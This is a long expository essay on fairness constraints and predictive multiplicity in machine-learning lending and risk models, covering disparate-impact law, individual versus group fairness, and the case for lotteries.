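| Original models, and the algorithm with a limit they already meet | running the algorithm without a binding constraint |
| The algorithm with that limit, and with a strict limit | making the constraint bind |
| Two algorithms with the same strict limit and similar accuracy | choice of algorithm |

Every model would have to return the same kind of output, and the bank would report both ambiguity and self-consistency. For methods that draw lots, it would separately count disagreement caused by the draws.

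Even this design can't always separate the algorithm's effect from the constraint's. If the original model already meets the limit, exponentiated gradient may apply no penalty and return that model. The algorithm would then appear to cause no disagreement until the constraint took effect, and any disagreement after that would come from both. The last comparison in the table helps here. If a second algorithm meets the same limit with the same accuracy and much less disagreement, as Leveraging did on ENEM, the bank could have avoided the extra disagreement without giving up the constraint.

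## Choosing the fairest of the equally accurate models

A bank with several equally accurate models can use group fairness to choose between them. It might train 100 models, discard the less accurate ones and keep the one with the smallest gap in acceptance rates between groups. The bank then has a reason for its choice, which it lacked when the choice depended on the random seed. But the reason concerns group rates, and two models with equal rates can still produce different decisions for Dana.

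### Finding the fairest model

Dai and colleagues represent a model as a list with one entry per person, which is 1 if the model's decision differs from the most accurate rule's and 0 if it doesn't. As in the four-bin example, each 1 adds |2p − 1| expected errors, where p is that person's true probability of a positive outcome.

Among N people, a model counts as equally accurate if

Σ θᵢ · |2pᵢ − 1| ≤ N · ε,

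where θᵢ is the entry for person i and ε is the tolerance. With 1,000 people and a tolerance of two percentage points, the bank can spend 20 expected errors on changes.

Finding the fairest model is then a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Each item is a possible change, its weight is the number of errors it adds, and its value is how much it narrows the gap. Suppose ten men and five women apply, and the most accurate rule accepts six men (60%) and two women (40%). Rejecting one more man narrows the gap by ten percentage points, but accepting one more woman narrows it by 20, because there are half as many women. If both changes add the same number of errors, accepting the woman is the better choice.

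| Change | Cost in expected errors | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the man at 0.54 | 0.08 | 10 points |
| Accept the woman at 0.45 | 0.10 | 20 points |
| Reject the man at 0.58 | 0.16 | 10 points |

A difference of 0.1 percentage points in the tolerance determines whether the woman at 0.45 gets a loan or the man at 0.54 loses his. A tolerance of 0.7 points allows the bank 0.105 extra errors, so it accepts the woman and closes the gap. A tolerance of 0.6 points allows only 0.09, so the bank rejects the man instead, and half the gap remains.

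Knapsack problems are generally hard because there are so many combinations to check. Statistical parity makes this one easy because every useful change within a group has the same value, so the bank should start with the changes that reduce accuracy least. It then only has to decide how many changes to make in each group. Dai and colleagues' algorithm sorts the people in each group by how much accuracy the bank would lose by changing their decisions. It tries each possible number of changes in one group and adds as many from the other as the accuracy limit allows, always starting with those that reduce accuracy least. This finds the exact optimum quickly, even for large populations.

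When the goal is equal true positive rates, changing some people's decisions narrows the gap more than changing others', because someone likely to repay counts for more of the rate. The algorithm then starts with the changes that narrow the gap most per unit of accuracy lost. The remaining gap is at most about 1/N larger than the smallest possible one.

### What parity costs in accuracy

Dai and colleagues applied the method to three datasets. They estimated each person's probability with logistic regression. Repeating the analysis with a more flexible method gave very similar results.

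| | German Credit | Adult | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 46,443 | 184,308 |
| Positive prediction | high credit risk | income above $50,000 | days in hospital that year |
| Smaller group | women (31.0%) | women (32.7%) | people over 60 (39.9%) |
| Accuracy loss that closes the gap | 0.4 points | slightly over 2 points | under 0.5 points |
| Decisions that a random model changes, at a tolerance of 2 points | 12% | 7% | 5% |

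In German Credit and Health, a positive prediction is unfavorable, so the gap is in how often the model flags people rather than how often it accepts them. The accuracy losses in the table are expected losses that assume the estimated probabilities are correct.

Picking a model at random from the set gives a much larger gap. On German Credit, with a tolerance of two points, the fairest of 40 random models would cut the gap by 46%, whereas the knapsack method removes it entirely with a tolerance of 0.4 points. On Health, random draws from the full set barely reduced the gap, although draws from linear models reduced it more.

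Dai and colleagues advise companies to search with the largest tolerance their business can accept, because the number of candidate models grows very fast as the tolerance rises. On German Credit, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 points increases the number from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. But a tolerance of 0.4 points is enough to reach parity on that dataset, so a bank that uses the knapsack method can't improve parity by raising it further. If the bank relies on random draws instead, a larger tolerance exposes more people to a changed decision.

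### How likely a decision is to change

Dai and colleagues also derive the probability that a random model from the set changes a particular person's decision. With w = |2p − 1|, it is

q(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(C · w)).

The formula comes from counting models. Changing Dana's decision uses w of the error budget, which leaves less for changing everyone else's. In a large population, this divides the number of ways to change the other decisions within the budget by exp(C · w). So for every model that changes her decision, there are exp(C · w) models that don't.

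The constant C depends on the tolerance and on how many people are near 0.5. In a large set, almost all models use nearly the whole tolerance, so C is the value at which the average of w · q(w) equals ε. If w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as it roughly is in German Credit, C is about 29 for a tolerance of 0.1 points and 6.4 for a tolerance of 2 points.

| Probability of a positive outcome | Chance of a change, tolerance 0.1 points | Chance of a change, tolerance 2 points |
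|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.3% | 22% |
| 0.7 | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

A larger tolerance for lost accuracy therefore changes decisions about people whose outcomes are much less uncertain. The share of decisions that change is also much larger than the loss of accuracy. On German Credit, accepting a two-point loss allows 12% of decisions to change, because most changes add only a fraction of an error on average.

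A person with a given predicted probability is more likely to get a changed decision on Adult or Health than on German Credit, even though fewer decisions change overall on Adult and Health. More people in those two datasets have confident predictions, so fewer decisions can be changed with little loss of accuracy. The random models have the same tolerance for lost accuracy, so they use it on changes that each reduce accuracy more.

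The formula applies to the largest possible set of models, including many that no ordinary training method would produce. When Dai and colleagues sampled logistic regressions, the ones accurate enough to qualify used on average only about 40% of the tolerance on German Credit, 15% on Adult and 2% on Health. A bank that trains one familiar kind of model may therefore change fewer decisions than the formula predicts.

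### Which groups get the changed decisions

On the German Credit dataset with a tolerance of 0.4 points, a random model and the parity-optimal model change about the same number of decisions but divide them very differently. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| | Women (310) | Men (690) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 6.2%, about 19 people | 5.1%, about 35 people | about 54 |
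| Parity-optimal model | 11.6%, about 36 people | 3.3%, about 23 people | about 59 |

The random model makes about a third of its changes to women's predictions, while the optimal model makes three-fifths. This is partly because there are fewer women than men, so changing one woman's prediction moves the women's rate by 0.32 percentage points, while changing one man's moves the men's rate by only 0.14. The optimal model will therefore change a woman's prediction even if that causes up to 2.2 times as many expected errors as changing a man's. The group thresholds that Zeng and colleagues derived have the same property, since the threshold moves farther for the smaller group.

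Women in this dataset are also closer to the threshold on average, so changing their decisions reduces accuracy less. Both conditions hold for people over 60 in the Health data.

Adult is different because the scores of men, the larger and better-off group, are more often near 0.5, so a randomly chosen model changes more of the men's predictions. Optimizing for parity shifts changes toward women, as on German Credit, but on Adult this narrows the difference between the groups instead of widening it.

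Which group a random model affects more can also depend on the tolerance. In an example from Dai and colleagues, everyone in one group has a probability of 0.6, while half of the other group is at 0.51 and half at 0.99. When the tolerance is very small, nearly all the changes affect the people at 0.51. When it is large enough, everyone in the first group is at risk of a change, while the people at 0.99 remain almost unaffected.

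Dai and colleagues say that on German Credit, optimizing for fairness worsens the inequality in who receives arbitrary predictions. This describes the random models better than the optimal one. In the data, 35.2% of women and 27.7% of men are labeled high-risk. If the most accurate rule also flags women more often, the optimal model removes the flag from 36 women and adds it to 23 men. These changes follow a stated rule and benefit the women.

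### Changed decisions and disagreement

A decision counts as changed if it differs from the most accurate rule's, even if all the fair models agree on it. If every fair model available to the bank made the same 59 changes on German Credit, each would differ from the most accurate rule for 5.9% of people, but the fair models would never disagree with each other.

Random models show the opposite pattern. Two of them disagree about a person when exactly one changes the decision, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). With evenly spread w and a tolerance of two points, each random model changes about 11% of decisions, but two of them disagree on roughly 16% of people. The figures of 12%, 7% and 5% are averages over models drawn without regard to fairness, so they don't measure how much fair models disagree.

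The arbitrariness that remains after a bank picks the fairest model depends on how the bank searches for it. Ganesh and colleagues point out that a developer can steer a model with an intentional choice, such as adding a fairness term to the training objective, without training many models. The effect of an arbitrary choice, such as a random seed, is known only after training, so the developer has to train several models and compare them. They add that few choices are purely intentional or purely arbitrary.

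A bank that keeps the fairest of 100 seeds chooses deliberately among models that differ arbitrarily. If it repeated the search with 100 new seeds, the new winner could have the same fairness gap but reject different people. The bank could tell Dana why it prefers this model to less fair ones, but not why she lost her loan while another member of her group kept hers. Comparing models by fairness may also leave no clear winner. Marx and colleagues, for example, found 102 near-ties on COMPAS.

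The knapsack method leaves less to chance because, apart from ties, it returns the same changes every time for the same probabilities and tolerance. But the probabilities come from a trained model, and another training run could move Dana to the other side of her group's threshold. The bank must also choose the groups, the fairness measure and the tolerance. Any of these choices can determine who gets a loan, but the bank can at least state and defend them in advance.

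### Disparate impact and less discriminatory alternatives

US law has a version of this search. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a practice that is neutral on its face can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces the doctrine through three federal statutes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for employment, the Fair Housing Act, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A disparate impact case has three steps.

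1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact, for example that a lender's model approves fewer Black applicants.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

Black and colleagues argue that the defendant should have to search for alternatives before using a model, and prove at the second step that it did. Their main premise is that equally accurate models with different disparities almost always exist. A lender can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. The lender also already compares many candidate models for accuracy, and it has the data, staff and training code, which a rejected applicant usually lacks.

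Black and colleagues find support in older law. After the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), several appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court described alternatives as something the plaintiff could prove at a third step, but federal guidelines from 1978 still expected employers to make a reasonable search for such alternatives when validating a hiring test. Congress adopted the Court's framework for employment in 1991. They argue that this framework gave plaintiffs another way to win but did not relieve employers of their burden.

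The law is also vague about how good an alternative must be. Some courts have required it to be equally effective, while the federal employment agency has suggested that comparable effectiveness is enough. The choice of standard matters as much as the tolerance does in the knapsack problem, as a dispute at the online lender Upstart shows.

Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its lending model, which approved Black applicants at a lower rate than non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor looked for alternative models by trying subsets of the input features and varying the training settings. It counted an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's, and found several with smaller disparities. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. The work had taken most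 of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

A duty to search would give lenders a reason to prefer one model, but it might push them toward search methods that leave more to chance. Black and colleagues consider it lawful to compare finished models by their effect on groups. They distinguish this from using race to decide individual cases, which the Supreme Court rejected for college admissions in 2023. They concede that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns. The knapsack method applies a different threshold to each group, so on this view it is harder to defend than picking the fairest of many models trained without regard to group.

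### Limits of the search

Even finding out whether an alternative is better can be difficult. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that measured performance isn't enough to show this. If no two applicants are identical, a plaintiff can always write a rule that is perfectly accurate on the lender's old records and has no disparity among its recent applicants, by accepting everyone in the old records who repaid and all the recent applicants. No lender could use such a rule. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to ask how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on new people, which requires judgment about such things as the model's complexity.

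A related problem arises in hindsight. Suppose two models looked identical during development and the lender picked one at random. A year later, the other turns out to have a smaller disparity among actual applicants. A plaintiff could present it as the alternative the lender should have chosen, although the lender had no way to know. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging past conduct by the data available before deployment, but note that later data may be a better guide to what the lender should do next.

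They also examine two excuses that a lender might offer. The first, that reducing the disparity must lower accuracy, is true only of models that are already very accurate. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, of whom 60 and 40 would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those applicants, which leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. Rejecting 20 good applicants from the first group closes the gap and leaves the model 90% accurate. A lender whose model is 80% accurate therefore can't claim that an equally accurate model without a gap is mathematically impossible. But the 90% figure depends on knowing in advance who will repay, so it doesn't show that the lender could build such a model.

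The second excuse is that the search takes too much computation. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. But they also show that a firm with full information can efficiently get very close to the best answer.

This result is compatible with the fast algorithm from Dai and colleagues because the two apply to different kinds of rule. Laufer and colleagues require the same decision for everyone with the same features, so each change can affect both groups, by amounts that depend on the features. Dai and colleagues allow a decision to change in one group alone, so all the useful changes in that group have the same value.

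Using the Adult data, Laufer and colleagues resampled the training records, trained up to 100 random forests and kept the one with the smallest disparity on a separate set of records. Training more forests led, on average, to a smaller disparity on new data, with no loss of usefulness to the firm. But it also made the search less likely to pick the forest that was fairest on new data. The bank's reason for preferring the chosen model therefore depends partly on which records it happened to use for the comparison.

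Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) propose a more exact search. According to Laufer and colleagues, it uses integer programming to find the least discriminatory linear classifier on a fixed dataset, with limits on both false positives and false negatives. If the search finds no less discriminatory alternative, this rules out only other linear classifiers on that dataset. Any alternative it does find must still perform well on new applicants.

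### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement since Black and colleagues wrote. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give it low priority. In August 2026, Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had joined other federal agencies in ending enforcement of such claims.

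The change goes furthest in lending. Officials at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once called rigorous searches for alternatives critical to compliance, but the bureau has since rewritten Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In June, the revision was still forthcoming, according to Lee (2026) in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the revision reverses the ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. It also bars some credit programs designed to reduce racial disparities.

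The center represents two organizations that challenged the revision in a Massachusetts federal court on October 29, 2026. The revised rule faces at least two lawsuits, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, so its future is uncertain. While it stands, a lender has much less reason under federal credit law to look for a fairer model among equally accurate ones.

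Employers still face disparate impact liability because Congress wrote it into Title VII. An agency can stop bringing cases but can't repeal the liability, and rejected applicants can still sue. State anti-discrimination laws are also separate from the federal rules, so a lender may still need to show that it looked for alternatives where state law covers unjustified disparate effects.

### A search among prison risk scores

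Singh and Castillo ran a search of this kind on records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons. They started from ten rules fitted for accuracy with different seeds, allowed accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point, and compared error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Pooling the results gave the 78 rules whose predictions for individuals mostly matched.

The rules could have agreed much less often. Singh and Castillo prove a lower bound on how often the models in any set must agree, given their average error rate. If 78 rules are each wrong about 35% of people, which is close to the original rules' error rate on new cases, two rules picked at random could agree as rarely as 54% of the time. The original rules agreed 91% of the time because they mostly made mistakes about the same people. Their disagreements were concentrated among people close to the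 threshold.

This is the best evidence so far that a search for fairness can end in stable decisions, but it doesn't show that fairness made them stable. Singh and Castillo did not build a comparison pool of rules chosen for accuracy alone. The fairness search also had little left to correct on new cases. The original rules' false positive rates differed between groups by up to 30 points in the training data, but by only 2.5 points on average among people released in 2019.

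The pool may also miss conflicts. The solver ran out of time before proving that it had found the best rules, and Singh and Castillo didn't check whether another qualifying rule would reverse a given person's prediction. The exact search by Marx and colleagues on COMPAS showed that a sample of models can miss many conflicts.

The 78 rules disagreed about roughly 30% of people. Singh and Castillo propose giving each of these people the lowest risk score that any rule in the pool assigns them. They base this on the legal principle of resolving doubt in favor of the defendant, and limit the argument to punitive decisions.

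| On people released in 2019 | Original rules, average | Lowest score in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 17.0% | 31.1% |

Accuracy rises mainly because 71% of these people did not reoffend, so lower scores are more often right. But the policy also misses nearly twice as many of those who did. Each decision has a reason, which it would not if the rule were chosen at random, but the outcome still depends on how many rules are in the pool. Adding a rule can lower a person's score but never raise it, so someone whom all 78 rules classify as high risk might have been classified as low risk if the search had kept one more.

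## Conflict with treating similar people alike

Statistical parity and equalized odds limit how far two groups' rates can differ, but not how differently a model can treat two particular people. Individual fairness does limit this, by requiring the model to treat similar people similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave this requirement the mathematical form that later researchers built on.

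Their definition uses two distances. The first, d(x, y), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different two people are for the task at hand, such as repaying a loan. The second, D, measures how differently a rule treats them. A rule M gives each person a probability of every outcome, and it is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, D can be the difference between two people's chances of acceptance. If Dana and Omar are 0.05 apart and Dana has a 60% chance of a loan, Omar's chance must be between 55% and 65%. Many rules can meet this condition, and the bank may choose the one that best serves its goals.

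The condition rules out most fixed thresholds. A fixed rule gives each person a 0 or 1 chance of acceptance, so it can treat two people differently only if they are at the maximum distance of 1. Suppose 21 applicants have scores of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. Each applicant must get the same decision as the next one up, so the only fixed rules that satisfy the condition are accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. A lottery that accepts each applicant with a probability equal to their score also satisfies it, and uses the scores.

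Petersen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, found that enforcing the condition on every pair of people greatly reduces accuracy, because it also restricts how differently a model can treat dissimilar people. They propose a local version that applies only to people within a small distance of each other. This is easier to meet, but a threshold in a crowded part of the range still fails it, because the people just above and just below the threshold are similar enough for the local version to apply.

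Choosing the distance is the hardest part. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organization would propose it. They concede that justifying access to such a distance is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. According to lecture notes from Duke University, any classifier is fair under some distance. For example, a bank free to choose the distance could declare everyone it accepts completely unlike everyone it rejects.

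### When individual fairness produces equal group rates

Dwork and colleagues show that the largest gap in acceptance rates an individually fair rule can produce between groups depends on the earthmover distance between them. If each group's distribution is a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance someone would have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other.

For example, half of group A might have a score of 0.7 and half 0.5, while half of group B have 0.6 and half 0.4. Moving every member of A down by 0.1 gives B's distribution, so the earthmover distance is 0.1. Dwork and colleagues prove that this distance is also the largest possible gap in acceptance rates under an individually fair rule. Accepting people with a probability equal to their score produces this gap, with rates of 60% for A and 50% for B.

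Individual fairness therefore guarantees near parity only when the groups are similar. If the earthmover distance were 0.4, an individually fair rule could have a gap of 40 percentage points, but it could also have no gap, because giving everyone the same chance is always individually fair.

Requiring both kinds of fairness can leave no other option. Dwork and colleagues describe a population with two clusters, one with low credit scores and one with high. People within a cluster are nearly identical, and the clusters are far apart. The following numbers assume a population of 1,000.

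| | Low-score cluster | High-score cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group S | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Group T | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Individual fairness requires that everyone in a cluster have about the same chance of acceptance. If that chance is a in the low cluster and b in the high one, the acceptance rate is 0.9a + 0.1b in group S and 0.1a + 0.9b in group T. These rates are equal only if a = b, so to satisfy both requirements, the bank has to ignore credit scores and give all 1,000 people the same chance.

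Dwork and colleagues keep individual fairness despite this conflict, because parity alone permits clear abuses. A lender could deliberately accept unqualified members of a group instead of qualified ones, then cite their defaults as a reason not to lend to that group. Individual fairness makes this harder, since the lender would also have to turn away similar qualified people from other groups.

"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes a compromise called "fair affirmative action", which enforces statistical parity and keeps individual fairness within each group but relaxes it between groups. The method matches each member of one group, S, to members of the other, T, so that the total distance between matched people is as small as possible. It treats each member of S the way it treats their matches. The strongest applicants in S might then get the same chances as the strongest in T, even if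 their scores are lower. Two people with the same features can therefore have different chances if they belong to different groups, as they can under separate group thresholds.

### Two separate complaints

A rejected applicant can complain that the model accepted someone almost identical to her, or that an equally good model would have accepted her. Dwork's condition deals with the first complaint, and predictive multiplicity gives rise to the second. Either complaint can be justified when the other is not.

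If a bank's training procedure returns the same model for every random seed, no applicant's outcome depends on the seed. But the bank can still treat similar applicants differently. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.501 gets a loan and an applicant who scores 0.499 doesn't.

The four-bin example contains the opposite case. One rule accepts nobody and another accepts everyone, so they disagree about every applicant. Each makes ten errors, and both are individually fair under any measure of distance between applicants, because each treats all 20 alike.

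A lottery can satisfy Dwork's condition and still leave outcomes to chance. If every applicant has a 40% chance of a loan, no one has a worse chance than a similar person, but two draws for the same person would give the same result only 52% of the time. The Duke notes describe the condition as fair only *ex ante*, meaning before the draw.

Making decisions less dependent on the random seed can mean treating similar people less alike. Suppose the threshold depends on the seed and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Before the bank picks a seed, the applicant at 0.501 has a 50.5% chance of a loan and the applicant at 0.499 has a 49.5% chance. Fixing the threshold at 0.5 would remove the dependence on the seed, but the first applicant would be certain of a loan and the second certain of rejection.

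### A man rejected to meet a parity target

The same person can make both complaints. When the bank with ten male and ten female applicants equalized its acceptance rates, the most accurate option was to accept a woman with a repayment probability of 0.48 and reject a man, Marc, with a probability of 0.53. Marc can complain that the bank accepted a woman who was slightly less likely to repay. He can also complain that a different random seed would have produced an equally accurate model that scored him at 0.61 and another man at 0.52, and the bank would then have rejected the other man.

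*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) starts from a similar case, in which a man loses a job interview after an employer adjusts its model. Binns argues that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle, and that the real disagreement is about why the groups' scores differ.

A bank might conclude that its clerks made women's repayment records look worse than men's by being more lenient with men who paid late. It could respond with a group measure, such as requiring parity, or with an individual measure, such as adjusting women's records before comparing them with men's. Binns gives the example of a college that decides unfair disadvantages lowered one group's admissions test scores by an average of 100 points, and so treats a 1500 from that group as equivalent to a 1600 from another. Either of the bank's measures could lead a man to object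 that he lost out to a less qualified woman.

If the bank instead concludes that the gap comes from people's own choices, it has no reason to require parity. It could compare applicants on their unadjusted records, or use a group measure that allows the gap, such as requiring scores to be equally well calibrated for men and women. On this view, Marc can object to the woman's loan only by disputing the bank's explanation of why women's scores are lower, not merely by pointing to his higher raw score.

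This is a good answer to Marc's first complaint if the bank's account explains enough of the gap. To rank the woman above him, the bank has to believe that her score is more than 0.05 too low. If it believes her score is only 0.03 too low, she moves up to 0.51 and Marc is still ahead, but parity still requires the bank to reject him. Binns illustrates the argument with the two extremes, where either injustice or choice explains most of the difference. In cases between these extremes, some conflict can remain even after everyone agrees on the facts.

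The argument doesn't address Marc's second complaint. He and the other man belong to the same group, so no view about injustice between men and women explains why one of them should lose his loan instead of the other.

Marc might ask the bank to judge him on his own circumstances instead of comparing him with other people. Binns calls this individual justice and argues that no fairness measure for models can provide it. Even an individually fair model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it judges each person by what similar people did. A human decision-maker can at least look for relevant facts that the model doesn't consider.

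### Whether an arbitrary rejection wrongs anyone

Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision by a lender or employer usually wrongs nobody. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary." If it means unpredictable, the decision usually wrongs nobody because applicants have a right to predictability only in special cases, such as when an employer has announced its criteria and people have relied on them. If it means unconstrained by rules, the complaint doesn't fit an algorithm, which follows rules by definition.

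Creel and Hellman think the most plausible meaning of calling a lender's rule "arbitrary" is that it serves the lender's own aims badly. But a lender owes applicants no duty to pursue its own profit efficiently. Rejecting applicants for some reasons, such as race, does wrong them, though not because those reasons are arbitrary. Creel and Hellman also see no need for a right against arbitrariness to explain laws that require lenders to give reasons, because such laws help expose forbidden reasons, let applicants correct false records and show them what to improve.

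Marc's second complaint fails by this standard. Every rule leads to some mistakes, so one mistake doesn't make a rule arbitrary. He would have to show that another rule would serve the bank better overall, and a model that is only equally accurate would not serve it better.

The situation changes if many lenders make the same mistake about Marc. Suppose half of all equally good models reject him. If five lenders each train their own model with an independent seed, the chance that all five reject him is about 3%. If all five buy the same model, the chance is 50%. Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong lies in this systematic exclusion. A rule with good reasons behind it can also cause such exclusion, but harm on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks.

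More disagreement between models could then help applicants, because it spreads rejections across more people. A fairness intervention that made five lenders' models disagree more would reduce Marc's risk of being rejected by all of them. That risk would rise if the lenders adopted the same "fair" model, or the same toolkit with the same settings. Ganesh and colleagues link uniform outcomes to such choices, which developers make by convention.

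Creel and Hellman's argument is most convincing for private decisions in areas with no set criteria. It is weaker where people have a separate right to reasons, as defendants in court do. The bank is also in an awkward position if it rejects Marc for the sake of fairness and then tells him it owes him no explanation.

### Asking the bank for a justification

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, see having many equally accurate models as an opportunity, because developers can pursue other values without giving up accuracy. But they also discuss the worry that developers may be unable to justify the model they choose. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, note that US credit laws require lenders to justify denying a loan, which is harder if an equally accurate model would have approved it.

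As with Dana, the bank can give Marc a reason for equalizing the group rates, but not for scoring him 0.53 instead of 0.61. Disparate-impact law doesn't help him either, because both models have the same group rates.

How serious this is depends on whether the bank has to justify its procedure or Marc's result. It can defend its procedure of rejecting the man closest to the threshold under a model trained in the normal way. Creel and Hellman would not ask for either justification. Krco and colleagues argue that when a fairness method changes one man's outcome instead of another's without justification, the choice may seem unfair even if the group rates are right.

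### The case for a lottery

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that fairness sometimes requires allocating by chance. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something that fairness requires others to take into account. If two patients need the only available kidney and are alike in every relevant way, they have equal claims to it. Giving it to one of them without a lottery overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives each a chance at the kidney, which Broome considers the next best thing to receiving it.

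Broome extends this to unequal claims. If one patient has a 0.51 chance of survival and the other 0.49, it would be odd for the second to have no chance of treatment when a slightly better prognosis would have given them an equal chance. Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions: people with stronger claims must have better chances, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. A lottery weighted by the strength of claims meets both.

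The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a very unfair result when claims are very unequal, because someone with a far stronger claim could lose. If the patients' chances of survival were 0.99 and 0.01, the second patient would still win the kidney 1% of the time. Each lottery lowers the expected chance that the kidney saves a life by 0.0098, so the average loss doesn't explain the difference between the two cases.

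Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to borderline cases. If 200 people applied for 50 places, the 25 with the strongest claims would get a place outright, and the next 50 would enter a lottery for the other 25. They tested a lottery like this on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. The lottery lowered the share of places that went to such people by only 0.8%.

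Another version uses the disagreement between models. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the same records. People whom all the models ranked high enough got a place, and the rest entered a lottery weighted by how many models had selected them.

| Random forests, Swiss records | Share of places that went to people out of work for a year or more |
|---|---|
| No lottery | 64.3% |
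| Lottery weighted by the models' disagreement | 64.1% |
| Lottery of the same size near the threshold | 63.7% |

The lottery based on disagreement allocated about a third of the places. The small loss suggests that the models were poor at predicting which of these people needed the help more.

In Marc's case, the bank could hold such a lottery among men. Suppose every model ranks the same four men in the top four, but four models out of ten rank Marc fifth and the other six rank another man fifth. Marc would then have a 40% chance of getting the last loan. The equalized-odds lottery based on yes-or-no predictions violates the condition that applicants with stronger claims must have better chances, because it gives an applicant with a score of 0.51 the same chance as one with 0.99.

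Picking one random seed would also give Marc a 40% chance, but the result would last longer than a lottery's. If the bank keeps a model that rejects Marc, it will reject him every time he applies with the same record, and so will other lenders that buy the model. In simulations by Jain and colleagues with more than two decision-makers, a lottery that reduced expected benefit by 2% cut the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected by over 20%.

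The argument applies only to scarce goods. If the bank has money for every applicant who is likely to repay, Marc's loan is scarce only because the bank chose to meet parity by rejecting men. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant separately. By their reasoning, a lottery that keeps some people in prison to equalize error rates would be unfair.

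### Arbitrariness without a fairness constraint

Keeping the bank's original model would not have avoided arbitrariness, because that model also came from a single seed, and another seed could have put Marc below 0.5. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* cites a result by Paes and colleagues (2023) that some multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite. Recorded features often don't determine who will do well. According to Jain and colleagues, 95% of people in a newer version of the Adult census data have the same recorded features as people in both the high-income and the low-income class.

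Disagreement is also uneven without a fairness constraint. In tests on nine credit datasets without one, *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* found more disagreement about people whose true outcome was the rarer one.

Stable models can also be unfair in a way that measures of disagreement don't detect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and all of them would repay. Without a fairness constraint, every random seed produces a model that rejects the same 10 men and the same 30 women. With a constraint, each model rejects 20 men and 20 women, but the seed determines which ones. Each model wrongly rejects 40 people in either case. The unconstrained models' decisions don't depend on the seed, but the same 30 women have no chance of a loan and bear three-quarters of the mistakes. The constraint splits the mistakes evenly between men and women and gives those 30 women a chance of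 a loan.

Someone who cares most about systematic exclusion, or about giving every claim a chance, has reason to prefer the second approach. People who want the bank to justify each rejection may still object, though making the same mistake consistently doesn't justify a rejection either. A rise in disagreement therefore has to be weighed against who was bearing the original model's errors, but a method that adds disagreement without improving fairness is still unjustified.

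### What people say when asked

Meyer and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share these concerns. They surveyed 358 adults in the United States, who first read an explanation of multiplicity and answered a comprehension question. Each participant then answered four questions about fairness, on a seven-point scale, for one of eight systems, such as tumor detection, tax audits or airline upgrades. Participants answered the four questions again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often as the first model but sometimes disagreed with the first model.

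Average ratings hardly changed, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = 0.703), and the stakes of the task made no significant difference. When Meyer and colleagues looked at the questions separately, ratings of whether the system would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system at all rose by 0.13. These shifts are small, and the researchers hadn't predicted them. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* cites this study for the claim that people "routinely" see multiplicity as unfair, which is much stronger than the study's results support.

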